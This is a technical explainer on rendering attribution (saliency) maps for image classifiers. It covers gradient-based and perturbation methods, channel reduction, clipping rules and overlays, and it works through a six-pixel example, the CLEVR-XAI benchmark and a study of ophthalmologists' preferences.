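# How attribution maps on images are drawn: grayscale maps, signed heatmaps, scaled inputs, masks and blended overlays

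## What an attribution map contains and how it becomes a picture

An attribution map is an array of numbers that gives each pixel of an image a value for its influence on an image classifier's output. Much of the literature calls it a saliency map. Developers use these maps to find faults in a model or its training data, and doctors can consult them beside a model's reading of a medical scan. The map for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than a million values, so almost everyone looks at a picture of the map instead of reading the numbers. A rendering is the whole procedure that turns the array into that picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, called the step from pixel values to colours "surprisingly nuanced" and found that it can strongly affect a viewer's impression.

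### Class scores and their attribution to pixels

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each category it can recognise. That number is the class score, and the category with the highest score is the prediction. Many networks then apply a function called softmax, which turns the scores $S_c$ into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities:

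$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

An attribution map can explain either a class's score before softmax or its probability after softmax, and the choice affects the map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the scores before softmax because the probability of a class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, used the softmax value because it depends on all the classes, so the attributions also reflect why the model scored one label above the others.

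Attributing a score means dividing responsibility for it among the pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of the input value $x_i$ to the output $F(x)$, relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of information, often a black image. They use a baseline because people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The definition doesn't specify how to compute $a_i$, and the methods below compute it differently.

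### The methods in brief

The simplest is the gradient. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook, describe an imaginary pixel whose red value goes from 232 to 233 while everything else stays the same, and the score for "cat" drops from 96.5% to 96.4%. The gradient is this ratio of output change to input change, for a vanishingly small change:

$$M_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

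Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the values for all pixels in one forward and one backward pass. Brightening a pixel slightly would raise the score if its value is positive and lower it if its value is negative. However, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, although increasing the input from 0 to 2 has raised the output from 0 to 1.

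Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. In a linear model, where the score is a sum of terms $w_i x_i$, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. A neural network is not linear, so the product only approximates that contribution. A pixel with the value 0 gets an attribution of 0 whatever its gradient.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$ and multiplies the average by the distance the pixel has travelled:

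$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the flat function above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the attribution is 1, the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. With a black baseline, though, a black pixel always receives 0 because it is the same as the baseline. Mucsányi and colleagues object that the black pixels of a black camera very likely do contribute to the prediction "camera".

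Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on a late layer of the network and not on the pixels. Such a layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, adds up the weighted grids and sets everything negative to zero:

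$$L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The Grad-CAM grid is coarse. For VGG and AlexNet it has 14 by 14 cells, so on an input of 224 by 224 pixels each cell covers a block of 16 by 16. To combine the grid with a pixel-level map, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge it by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cells with gradual transitions. Blobs in a Grad-CAM picture look smooth because of this enlargement.

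Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to models under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from the average prediction, reveals the features of the input one at a time and records how much each new feature changes the expected output. The change depends on which features came before, so the method averages over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $N$ is the set of all features, the value of feature $i$ is

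$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

These values also add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still give different attributions. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation attributes ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

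The number of orders grows so fast that nobody can run the full calculation pixel by pixel. For images the features are usually superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, uses superpixels too. It greys out random selections of them, runs the classifier on each altered image $z$, and fits a linear model to the outputs by minimising

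$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2$$

where $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros for patches present or greyed out, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to images close to the original. The fitted weights $w$ are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many weights may differ from zero, to 10 in their image example.

Occlusion is an older and cruder method. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". The attribution is the drop in probability, so the important places are those where the recorded probability is low.

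### Signs, channels and the six-pixel example

All these methods except Grad-CAM, whose last operation removes negative values, can produce both positive and negative numbers. Methods that work on raw inputs attribute influence separately to the red, green and blue values of each colour pixel, so their maps start with three numbers per pixel. In LIME and Shapley maps built on superpixels, all the pixels in a patch share one number.

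Renderings are easiest to compare on a map small enough to check by hand. The six-pixel example is an invented row of grey pixels, with one attribution each:

| Pixel | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +20 | +4 | +2 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Brightness (0 is black, 1 is white) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Pixel B is black but has an attribution of +4, so the values must come from a method that can give a black pixel a non-zero value, such as the plain gradient. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline would both give it 0. Pixel F is the brightest in the row but has no influence.

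### From numbers to picture, step by step

Rendering begins with channel reduction, which turns a pixel's three colour attributions into one number. For a pixel with +3 for red, −2 for green and +1 for blue, the plain sum is 2, the sum of absolute values is 6, the largest magnitude is 3, and the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squares) is about 3.7. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest magnitude, and Mucsányi and colleagues say that SmoothGrad uses the sum of absolute values. Of the four methods, only the plain sum keeps the sign and leaves the map's total unchanged, but it also lets strong channels with opposite signs cancel, so +5 and −5 give 0.

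The next choice is whether to show positive and negative values differently, discard the negative ones, or take absolute values. Taking absolute values makes D look exactly like B, and a section below covers the dispute over what this loses.

The values are then scaled to the range a screen can display, which is 0 to 255 for 8-bit images. Linear scaling maps the largest magnitude to 255 and the rest in proportion. If every attribution in the map were a hundred times smaller, the picture would be the same, so separately scaled pictures can't be compared for overall strength. The values may be clipped before scaling, which sets every value above a chosen limit, often the 99th percentile, to that limit. This is done because a few pixels usually have far larger attributions than the rest.

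A colour map then assigns a colour to each scaled number. A sequential colour map runs from low to high, for instance from black to white, and suits values without a sign. A diverging colour map has a neutral colour at zero and a different hue on each side. A poor choice of map or limits produces errors that look like findings. If a program stretches a black-to-white scale over the six pixels from their minimum of −4 to their maximum of +20, D becomes black and F, which has no influence, becomes dark grey, one sixth of the way to white. A diverging map over the same limits is worse, because its neutral colour falls at +8 and B, at +4, gets the hue meant for negative values. The limits have to be symmetric, here −20 and +20, to keep the neutral colour at zero.

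There is no standard color scheme. The 2019 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues shows positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. Smilkov and colleagues compare two classes in one image with a scale from blue through grey to red, with red on the positive side. In the opening figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks a high score for the class in some panels, but blue marks the evidence in the panels made by occlusion, where the plotted quantity is low at the important places. A reader who skips the caption could read the occlusion panels backwards.

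A rendering can also express attribution as opacity, usually written alpha, the weight from 0 to 1 of the upper layer when two images are mixed:

$$\text{result} = \alpha \cdot \text{upper} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{lower}$$

Pure red has the channel values (1, 0, 0). Blending it at an opacity of 0.5 over pixel D, whose grey is (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), gives (0.8, 0.3, 0.3), a dull red. The colour on the screen therefore depends on the photograph as well as the attribution. Opacity can be the same everywhere, or it can vary with the attribution so that the photograph stays visible where the attribution is weak.

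The map can be shown beside the photograph, laid over it as a coloured layer, multiplied with it or used to cut parts of it away. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe the colour-coded heatmap laid over the image as the most common form of explanation that highlights regions. An overlay obscures the photograph, but two pictures side by side leave the viewer to match positions by eye. Sundararajan and colleagues (2019) laid the colours over a greyscale copy of the photograph, which at least keeps the map's colours separate from those of the scene.

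The same 2019 paper smooths the result with two standard operations. Closing fills small holes in the highlighted areas, and opening removes small stray specks. Smoothing appears late in this list, but a program can run it earlier, and the order affects the picture. Averaging D with its neighbours C and E gives −1 if the values keep their signs, but about 2.3 if the program takes absolute values first, so D changes from a weakly negative pixel to a moderately important one. SmoothGrad, despite its name, is a different technique that adds random noise to many copies of the photograph and averages their gradients, so it alters the attributions before any drawing begins.

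The last step is to label the picture. A map explains the score of one class, and the same photograph has a different map for every other class, so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend printing the class name and its score on the picture. They also recommend stating whether the colours distinguish positive from negative attributions.

### Three causes of a misleading picture

When a picture highlights something odd, the rendering is only one possible cause. Sundararajan and colleagues in 2019 gave at least three reasons why a person may find an explanation hard to understand: the model relies on different evidence than a person does, the attribution method misrepresents how the model operates, or the visualisation distorts the attribution numbers.

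The first two are hard to tell apart. In the 2017 paper on integrated gradients, the map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly highlights pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. The leaf may have helped the classifier, since these butterflies sit on such leaves, or the method may have put the credit in the wrong place. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a misbehaving model from a misbehaving method, or either one from artefacts caused by altering the image for the test.

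From here on, the subject is distortion by the rendering, which is easier to establish because anyone who has the array can compare the picture with it. If B and D appear in the same colour at the same brightness, the picture has lost the difference between +4 and −4, whether or not −4 was an accurate attribution for pixel D.

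## Grayscale maps of absolute gradient values

The simplest way to draw an attribution map is as a grayscale image in which brighter pixels have more influence on the class score. Simonyan and colleagues drew gradient maps this way in 2013, and Smilkov and colleagues did the same for SmoothGrad in 2017. Both groups took absolute values of the gradients, so their maps show how strongly each pixel affects the score but not in which direction.

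### From gradients to shades of grey

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class score. They started from a linear model, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, in which each pixel has a fixed weight. Weights of −4 and +4 move the score equally far in opposite directions, so pixels can be ranked by the absolute value of their weights. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it very close to a given photograph, and the weights of that function are the gradients. The pixels with the largest absolute gradients need the least change to shift the score by a given amount. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object.

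Of each pixel's three colour gradients they kept the largest magnitude:

$$M_{ij} = \max_c |w_{ijc}|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, and $c$ is the colour channel. They used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Locating an object doesn't require the gradient's sign. Their error rate was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but the winning system, unlike theirs, was trained on more than image labels.

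To draw such a map, a teaching notebook on CoCalc takes absolute gradients, adds them over the three channels and scales the result so that the maximum becomes 255, which is white. On the six-pixel example, which has one attribution per pixel and needs no channel reduction, the same procedure gives these values:

| Pixel | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +20 | +4 | +2 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
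| Absolute value | 20 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey value | 255 | 51 | 26 | 51 | 13 | 0 |

Pixels B and D have gradients of opposite sign but the same grey value, 51. Pixel F correctly appears black, but few people would notice the difference between its value of 0 and pixel E's 13. Pixel A alone sets the scale, which leaves every other pixel dark. Many programs therefore clip the largest values before scaling, as the next section describes.

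This rendering also hides a sign reversal in the notebook, which differentiates the loss (the error measure that training minimises) rather than the class score. For a single target class the loss is $-\log P_c$, so its gradient is the gradient of the probability multiplied by $-1/P_c$. This reverses every sign and multiplies every value by the same factor. Taking absolute values removes the reversal and scaling removes the factor, so the grayscale map is identical to one made from the gradient of the probability. In a signed heatmap, the two colours would be swapped.

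### Channel reductions compared

Suppose a pixel has the gradients +3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue. A classifier that tells ripe tomatoes from unripe ones could produce such a pixel, since more red and less green would both raise the score for "ripe". The table compares it, as pixel P, with two other invented pixels:

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Plain sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value | Euclidean norm |
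|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +3, −3, 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Q | +2, +2, +2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3.5 |
| R | +5, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The plain sum makes P black and Q the brightest of the three, while the largest absolute value makes Q the darkest and R the brightest. A viewer comparing two such pictures could easily think they came from different models, even though the gradients are the same in every column.

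Each reduction measures something different. The plain sum is the change in the score when all three channels rise by the same small amount, which brightens the pixel without changing its colour balance. For P, that change is zero. The sum of absolute values is the most the score can change if every channel may shift by one small unit in either direction. The largest absolute value is the most it can change if only one channel may shift. A classifier that relies on colour can therefore depend heavily on pixels whose plain sum is close to zero.

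The order of operations determines which of these a program computes. Captum, an open-source attribution library from Meta, adds the channels and then takes the absolute value of the total, so P gets |3 − 3 + 0| = 0 and vanishes. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) take absolute values first and then add, so P gets |3| + |−3| + |0| = 6. They attribute this order to SmoothGrad. The grayscale function of histox, a Python library, also adds absolute values.

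Captum sums the channels before taking absolute values, so the same function can draw positive values, negative values, both or absolute values from one sum. The first three options need that sum to keep its sign. The plain sum also preserves the completeness of integrated gradients. But "absolute value" is Captum's default setting, and a user who chooses it to avoid losing negative influence may not realise that positive and negative channel values have already cancelled within each pixel. Captum also draws these maps in shades of blue by default, with darker shades for stronger values, which is the reverse of the grey convention.

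### The CLEVR-XAI benchmark

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, compared attribution methods on images where they knew which pixels ought to matter. They found no consensus in the literature on how to combine the channels into one value per pixel, so they tried ten ways with each method. Four of the ten set negative values to zero first.

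The benchmark's images are computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 simple solids on a grey surface. A network receives a scene and must answer a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The answer depends on one object, so most of the attribution in a good map should fall on that object. The benchmark has 10,000 scenes and 39,761 of these simple questions, plus 100,000 harder ones that can involve several objects.

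Arras and colleagues scored the maps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on the object:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\text{attribution on the object}}{\text{attribution in the whole image}}$$

Rank accuracy uses only the order of the values. If the object covers $K$ pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the map's $K$ highest-valued pixels that lie on the object.

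The best way to reduce the channels to one value depended on the score. The squared Euclidean norm did best on mass accuracy, though for some methods negative values were removed first. The largest absolute value, which Simonyan and colleagues had used, did best on rank accuracy for every method that had channels to reduce.

Squaring can raise mass accuracy without finding the right pixels any better. Suppose the object in the six-pixel example covers only pixel A. With absolute values, A has 20 of a total of 31, a mass accuracy of 0.65. With squares it has 400 of 437, or 0.92, although the attributions haven't changed. Rank accuracy is 1 in both cases because squaring preserves the order. The squared picture would have the grey values 255, 10, 3, 10, 1 and 0, so B and D would almost disappear. The reduction with the best mass accuracy can therefore also hide the most from a viewer.

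The mean scores on the simple questions, for methods that appear in this report, were:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Arras and colleagues report each method's score only under its best reduction, so readers can't tell from the table how much a worse choice would have lowered the score. They also tuned each method's other settings on the benchmark itself, which a developer with an ordinary photograph can't do. The scores come from one network with four convolutional layers and images of 128 by 128 pixels, so they are more useful as history than as guidance for current models.

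The benchmark also assumes that the network bases its answer on the object it has to describe. To test this, Arras and colleagues repeated the tuning with only questions about colour, which can't be answered from anywhere else in the scene. The accuracy of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02, which supports the assumption for this network. They acknowledge that the network could identify shapes from shadows, which their object masks leave out.

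### The case for dropping the sign, and its limit

Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggested this may be because a gradient's sign can depend on whether the object is darker or brighter than its background. For example, a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a bright ball on a dark background has positive ones, though the classifier recognises a ball in both.

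For example, suppose a toy classifier's score for "ball" is the contrast $S = |b - g|$, where $b$ is the average brightness of the ball and $g$ that of the background. If the ball is dark, with $b = 0.2$ and $g = 0.8$, brightening it reduces the contrast, so the gradient with respect to $b$ is −1. If the two values are swapped, the gradient is +1. The evidence for a ball is the same in both photographs, but the gradients match only in absolute value. The gradient for the background always has the opposite sign to that for the ball. If the ball covers 100 pixels and the background 900, each ball pixel has a gradient of magnitude 1/100 and each background pixel 1/900, so the ball is nine times as bright in the grayscale map.

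A negative gradient on the dark ball therefore means only that a slightly brighter ball would have scored lower, not that the ball is evidence against the class. Integrated gradients with a black baseline have the same problem here, because they assign −0.2 to the dark ball and +0.8 to the bright one.

Smilkov and colleagues limited the argument to data in which objects vary in brightness against their surroundings. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digit is always white, so a positive gradient indicates a signal for the class. For example, closing the two gaps on the left of a "3" turns it into an "8". For the class "3", the pixels in those gaps would probably have negative gradients, because ink there would lower the score, while the strokes would have positive ones. An absolute map shows strokes and gaps in the same shade, so the viewer can't tell where ink would raise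 the score and where it would lower it.

So the choice depends on the data, and Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye which maps were "clearer". The sign also matters in tests that compare maps from trained and randomised networks (see the section on signed heatmaps).

### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like scattered specks. Smilkov and colleagues show one for the class "gazelle" whose bright pixels match the animal only roughly. They suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look the same to a person. To test this, they tracked one pixel's gradients while very slightly changing the whole photograph. The pixel's gradients for red, green and blue changed considerably, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly and a person couldn't have told the first from the last.

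SmoothGrad evens these fluctuations out by averaging the gradient over $n$ copies of the photograph, each with random noise $\varepsilon_k$ added:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that a noise level of 10 to 20% of the image's brightness range worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference.

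The formula averages the signed gradients and then takes the absolute value. Suppose four noisy copies of the six-pixel row give B the gradients +5, +3, +4 and +4, and give D −9, +6, −7 and +6. The means are +4 and −1. If A stays at +20, B keeps its grey value of 51 and D falls to 13, although the two pixels looked identical before. Taking absolute values first would give D a mean of 7 and a grey value of 89, making it brighter than B. Simonyan and colleagues had also averaged maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph, but those maps already contained absolute values, so opposite signs couldn't cancel.

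Blurring the finished picture mixes each pixel with its neighbours, whereas SmoothGrad mixes a pixel's gradient with the gradients of the same pixel in similar images. If a program replaces each grey value in the six-pixel picture with the average of itself and its two neighbours, B rises to 111 because it sits next to A, and D drops to 30. The blur separates B from D only because of their positions. A blur needs only the picture, while SmoothGrad has to run the classifier again for every copy. Arras and colleagues used both, blurring all their heatmaps, including those from SmoothGrad, before laying them over the scenes.

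The averaged map may not be a more accurate account of the classifier. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that scattered pixels might be central to a network's decision, in which case averaging would remove accurate information. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than plain gradient maps, but more coherent maps aren't necessarily more accurate.

The CLEVR-XAI scores only partly support SmoothGrad. Tuned to 300 copies and 5% noise, it reached a mass accuracy of 0.60, against 0.49 for the plain gradient. With at most 100 copies and at least 10% noise, closer to what Smilkov and colleagues had suggested, its score fell by at least 0.10, so it was not much better than the plain gradient. On objects larger than 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient scored slightly higher than even the tuned version, 0.82 to 0.80. The SmoothGrad variant with the best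 mass accuracy squared the gradients before averaging them, so opposite signs couldn't cancel there either.

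## Clipping the largest values, tested on retinal scans

Real maps have outliers like pixel A, and Smilkov and colleagues observed that these can throw off a colour scale completely. Without clipping, Mucsányi and colleagues warn, a map can come close to a single bright pixel on black. With the usual limit, the 99th percentile $P_{99}$, a map of non-negative values $M_i$ gets the following brightness, from 0 to 1:

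$$b_i = \min\!\left(\frac{M_i}{P_{99}},\ 1\right)$$

In 2019, Sundararajan and colleagues measured how much of an attribution map stays invisible when its largest values are not clipped. They then asked eye doctors to compare clipped and unclipped pictures.

### How much a linear scale hides

Their main example is a photograph of a fireboat spraying jets of water. GoogleNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, labelled it "fireboat", and they computed integrated gradients for that label with a black baseline. They drew only the positive attributions, in green, with brightness proportional to the value. The picture highlights the jets on the left but not those on the right or the boat's structure. A viewer could easily conclude that the classifier had ignored the boat.

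As a check, Sundararajan and colleagues drew another picture with only the 500 strongest pixels, and it looked much like the first. Those pixels hold 7.7% of the total attribution, so the original picture's coverage, the share of the attribution that a viewer can see, was only about 8%.

Coverage is low because a few pixels have very large attributions, while many have small ones that together make up most of the total. Across 63 images, a map had to show about 150,000 of an image's roughly one million pixels to cover 80% of the attribution, but linear scaling showed only about 500. The problem isn't specific to one attribution method, since the results were similar for integrated gradients, gradient times input and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

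The fireboat map also shows how clipping helps. Its strongest pixel has about 25 times the attribution of the pixel that brings the sum, counted from the strongest down, to 75% of the total. If the strongest pixel gets brightness 255, the weaker one gets 255/25, or about 10, which looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile lowers the ratio to 5, so the weaker pixel gets about 51 and becomes visible. The clipping limit is therefore about a fifth of the original maximum, and every pixel above it gets the same full green.

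Sundararajan and colleagues describe clipping as a trade-off between two of their four principles for drawing attributions. Graphical integrity, which they take from Edward Tufte, a writer on statistical graphics, requires a picture to keep the true proportions of the numbers. A feature with twice the attribution should look twice as bright, although they acknowledge that this is hard to achieve exactly because people don't perceive brightness linearly. Coverage, which they introduced, requires a large fraction of the important features to be visible. Clipping sacrifices graphical integrity for the top 1% of pixels to improve coverage among the rest. The other two principles, morphological clarity and layer separation, concern the shapes in the picture and the photograph underneath.

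In the six-pixel example, a limit of 4 has this effect on the grayscale map of absolute values:

| Pixel | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +20 | +4 | +2 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Grey value, unclipped | 255 | 51 | 26 | 51 | 13 | 0 |
| Grey value, clipped at 4 | 255 | 255 | 128 | 255 | 64 | 0 |

A and B are now equally white, although A has five times B's attribution, but C and E are easy to see. For a viewer who can't distinguish greys below 50 from black, coverage rises from 28/31 (90%) to 100%.

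### Two rules for choosing the limit

Some programs set the limit by a share of the pixels and others by a share of the total attribution. SignXAI, a Python library, uses the share of pixels and clips absolute values beyond a given percentile. Captum, which uses the share of attribution, adds up the absolute values from smallest to largest until the sum reaches 98% of the total. The value at that point becomes the limit, so the pixels above it hold at most 2% of the attribution.

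The two rules can produce opposite pictures. Take an invented map of 10,000 pixels, of which 50 have an attribution of 100 and 9,950 have an attribution of 1:

| Rule | Limit | Grey value of the 50 strong pixels | Grey value of the 9,950 weak pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile of the pixels | 1 | 255 | 255 |
| Top 2% of the attribution | 100 | 255 | 3 |

The strong pixels make up only 0.5% of the image, so the 99th percentile is 1 and the whole picture is white, which hides the hundredfold difference between strong and weak pixels. Under Captum's rule, the weak pixels add up to 9,950 of a total of 14,950. The running sum reaches the required 14,651 only among the strong pixels, so the limit is 100. The picture then shows 50 white dots on a near-black background, and the weak pixels are almost invisible even though they hold two-thirds of the attribution.

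With 150 strong pixels instead of 50, the 99th percentile would also be 100 and the pictures would match. A limit based on pixels therefore depends on how much of the image the strong area fills. In an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, 1% of the pixels would fill a square about 102 pixels wide. If the strongest attributions all fall on an object smaller than that, the whole object can be above the limit, and the picture then shows no differences within it.

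A limit based on share of total attribution can clip nothing when one pixel dominates. In the six-pixel example, A holds 65% of the total, so Captum's default setting of 2 leaves the limit at 20. Lowering the limit to 4 would require a setting of about 65. The 80th percentile by pixel count is 4.

A setting's name doesn't always make clear which clipping rule it applies. Nain (2020), in *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients*, a tutorial for the Keras programming library, has a setting called "clip_above_percentile", but the code computes the cutoff from the running sum of attributions. A drawing script on GitHub, *visualization.py*, does the same under the same name. Sundararajan and colleagues, by contrast, describe their 99th percentile as affecting the top 1% of pixels, so copying the number 99 from one program to another can change the picture. The explanation library Alibi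 contains both rules. Seldon's *alibi.utils.visualization* lists a default of 2% of the attribution for image maps, and a separate heatmap function that can use the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the values.

Many programs also have a lower limit, below which they draw nothing. Nain's code combines it with the upper limit:

$$b = \frac{|a| - e}{m - e}$$

Here $a$ is the attribution, $m$ is the upper limit and $e$ is the lower limit. The code sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. With $m = 4$ and $e = 1$, pixel B gets a brightness of 1 and pixel C gets ⅓, so B looks three times as bright as C although its attribution is only twice as large. Subtracting a lower limit changes the proportions throughout the range, whereas an upper limit alone preserves the proportions between values below it.

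Google Cloud's *Configure visualization settings for AutoML image classification* suggests a lower limit of 70 and an upper limit of 99.9 as a starting point for integrated gradients. It shows one explanation at several settings, labeled from "Highly predictive only" to "Almost all". It also describes the upper limit as excluding attributions above it from the highlighted areas. Taken literally, that would remove the strongest pixels, whereas clipping draws them at full brightness.

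### From clipped pixels to outlines

Clipping brightens stray pixels along with important ones, which conflicts with morphological clarity, the principle that highlighted features should have a clear form. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore follow clipping with closing and opening, the clean-up operations from the first section. Closing consists of dilation, which replaces each value with the largest in its neighbourhood, followed by erosion, which replaces each value with the smallest. Opening applies the same two steps in reverse order.

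Suppose the neighbourhood is a pixel and the pixels directly beside it. Closing then changes the clipped absolute values in the six-pixel example from 4, 4, 2, 4, 1, 0 to 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, and opening afterwards changes nothing. C is now as bright as A, although its attribution is a tenth of A's. F, which has no influence on the score, has changed from black to the same grey as E.

Opening can remove real evidence. According to bioimagebook's *Morphological operations*, it largely preserves the sizes of most objects but completely removes the smallest or thinnest. On a retinal scan, the smallest objects may be signs of disease. Like SmoothGrad's averaging, opening can also hide scattered pixels that the classifier used, so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a separate control for it.

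Layer separation is the principle that a viewer should be able to see both the photograph and the attributions. Green pixels over a greyscale copy satisfy it only partly, because they cover details of the photograph. An interactive display could let the viewer switch the colours off. For a still picture, Sundararajan and colleagues draw outlines around the important regions, in four steps:

1. Set every non-zero attribution to 1, which gives a map of ones and zeros.
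2. Group the ones that touch each other into regions.
3. Add up the original attributions inside each region and keep the regions with the highest sums.
4. Remove the interior of each region, so that only its border remains.

The lower limit strongly affects the outline because any non-zero value counts as part of a region. In the six-pixel example, closing left no zeros, so the outline would surround the whole row. If the program first set values of 1 or less to zero, the outline would surround only A to D. In both cases, the outline doesn't show that A is the strongest pixel inside it.

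Nain implements the third step differently. His code replaces the attributions with ones before summing each region, so it ranks regions by area, and it keeps at most three. A small region with strong attributions can therefore lose its outline to a large region with weak ones. To draw the border, the code erodes each region by one layer of pixels and keeps the removed layer. Sundararajan and colleagues describe this step as opening, but opening would return a solid rectangle unchanged and leave no border to draw.

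Google Cloud's image classification product shows integrated gradients as outlines by default. These outlines resemble the contour lines that other researchers tested on lay viewers, as a later section describes.

### What five ophthalmologists preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues tested whether these changes help experts. They used integrated gradients to explain a classifier that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. Five board-certified ophthalmologists took part, and two of them judged each image independently.

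The doctor first graded the photograph by itself on a five-level severity scale or marked it as ungradeable. The doctor then saw two renderings of the same attribution map side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported the evaluation. The doctor could also tick reasons, such as a picture missing important features or highlighting irrelevant ones.

One experiment compared unclipped maps with clipped ones on 87 images. Clipping capped values above the 95th percentile and set values below the 30th to zero. The doctors preferred the unclipped maps by about 2 to 1. The other experiment compared the same clipped maps with outlines on 51 images, and the doctors preferred the outlines, again by about 2 to 1.

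The preference for unclipped maps weakened the argument about coverage, although the paper's own example of a retinal scan had suggested that clipping helped. Specialists had found severe retinopathy in the scan, with microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and haemorrhages throughout the retina. The unclipped picture missed many of these lesions, particularly at the lower right, and only weakly highlighted a vessel abnormality that matters for diagnosing the severe form. Both doctors who judged this scan preferred the clipped picture.

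Across all 87 images, the doctors preferred the clipped picture in only about a third of the comparisons, mostly those where the unclipped one had missed a feature. When the unclipped picture already showed the essential features, the extra highlights in the clipped one seemed irrelevant to them. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that their limits had probably been too aggressive, and suggested a slider that lets viewers set the coverage.

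The test can't show whether a milder limit would have done better. If both percentiles are taken over pixels, a limit at the 95th saturates five times as many pixels as the 99th-percentile limit used on the fireboat. The test also changed the upper and lower limits together, so the doctors' choices don't separate the two effects. The upper limit probably caused the irrelevant highlights, since a lower limit that sets faint values to zero can only remove them.

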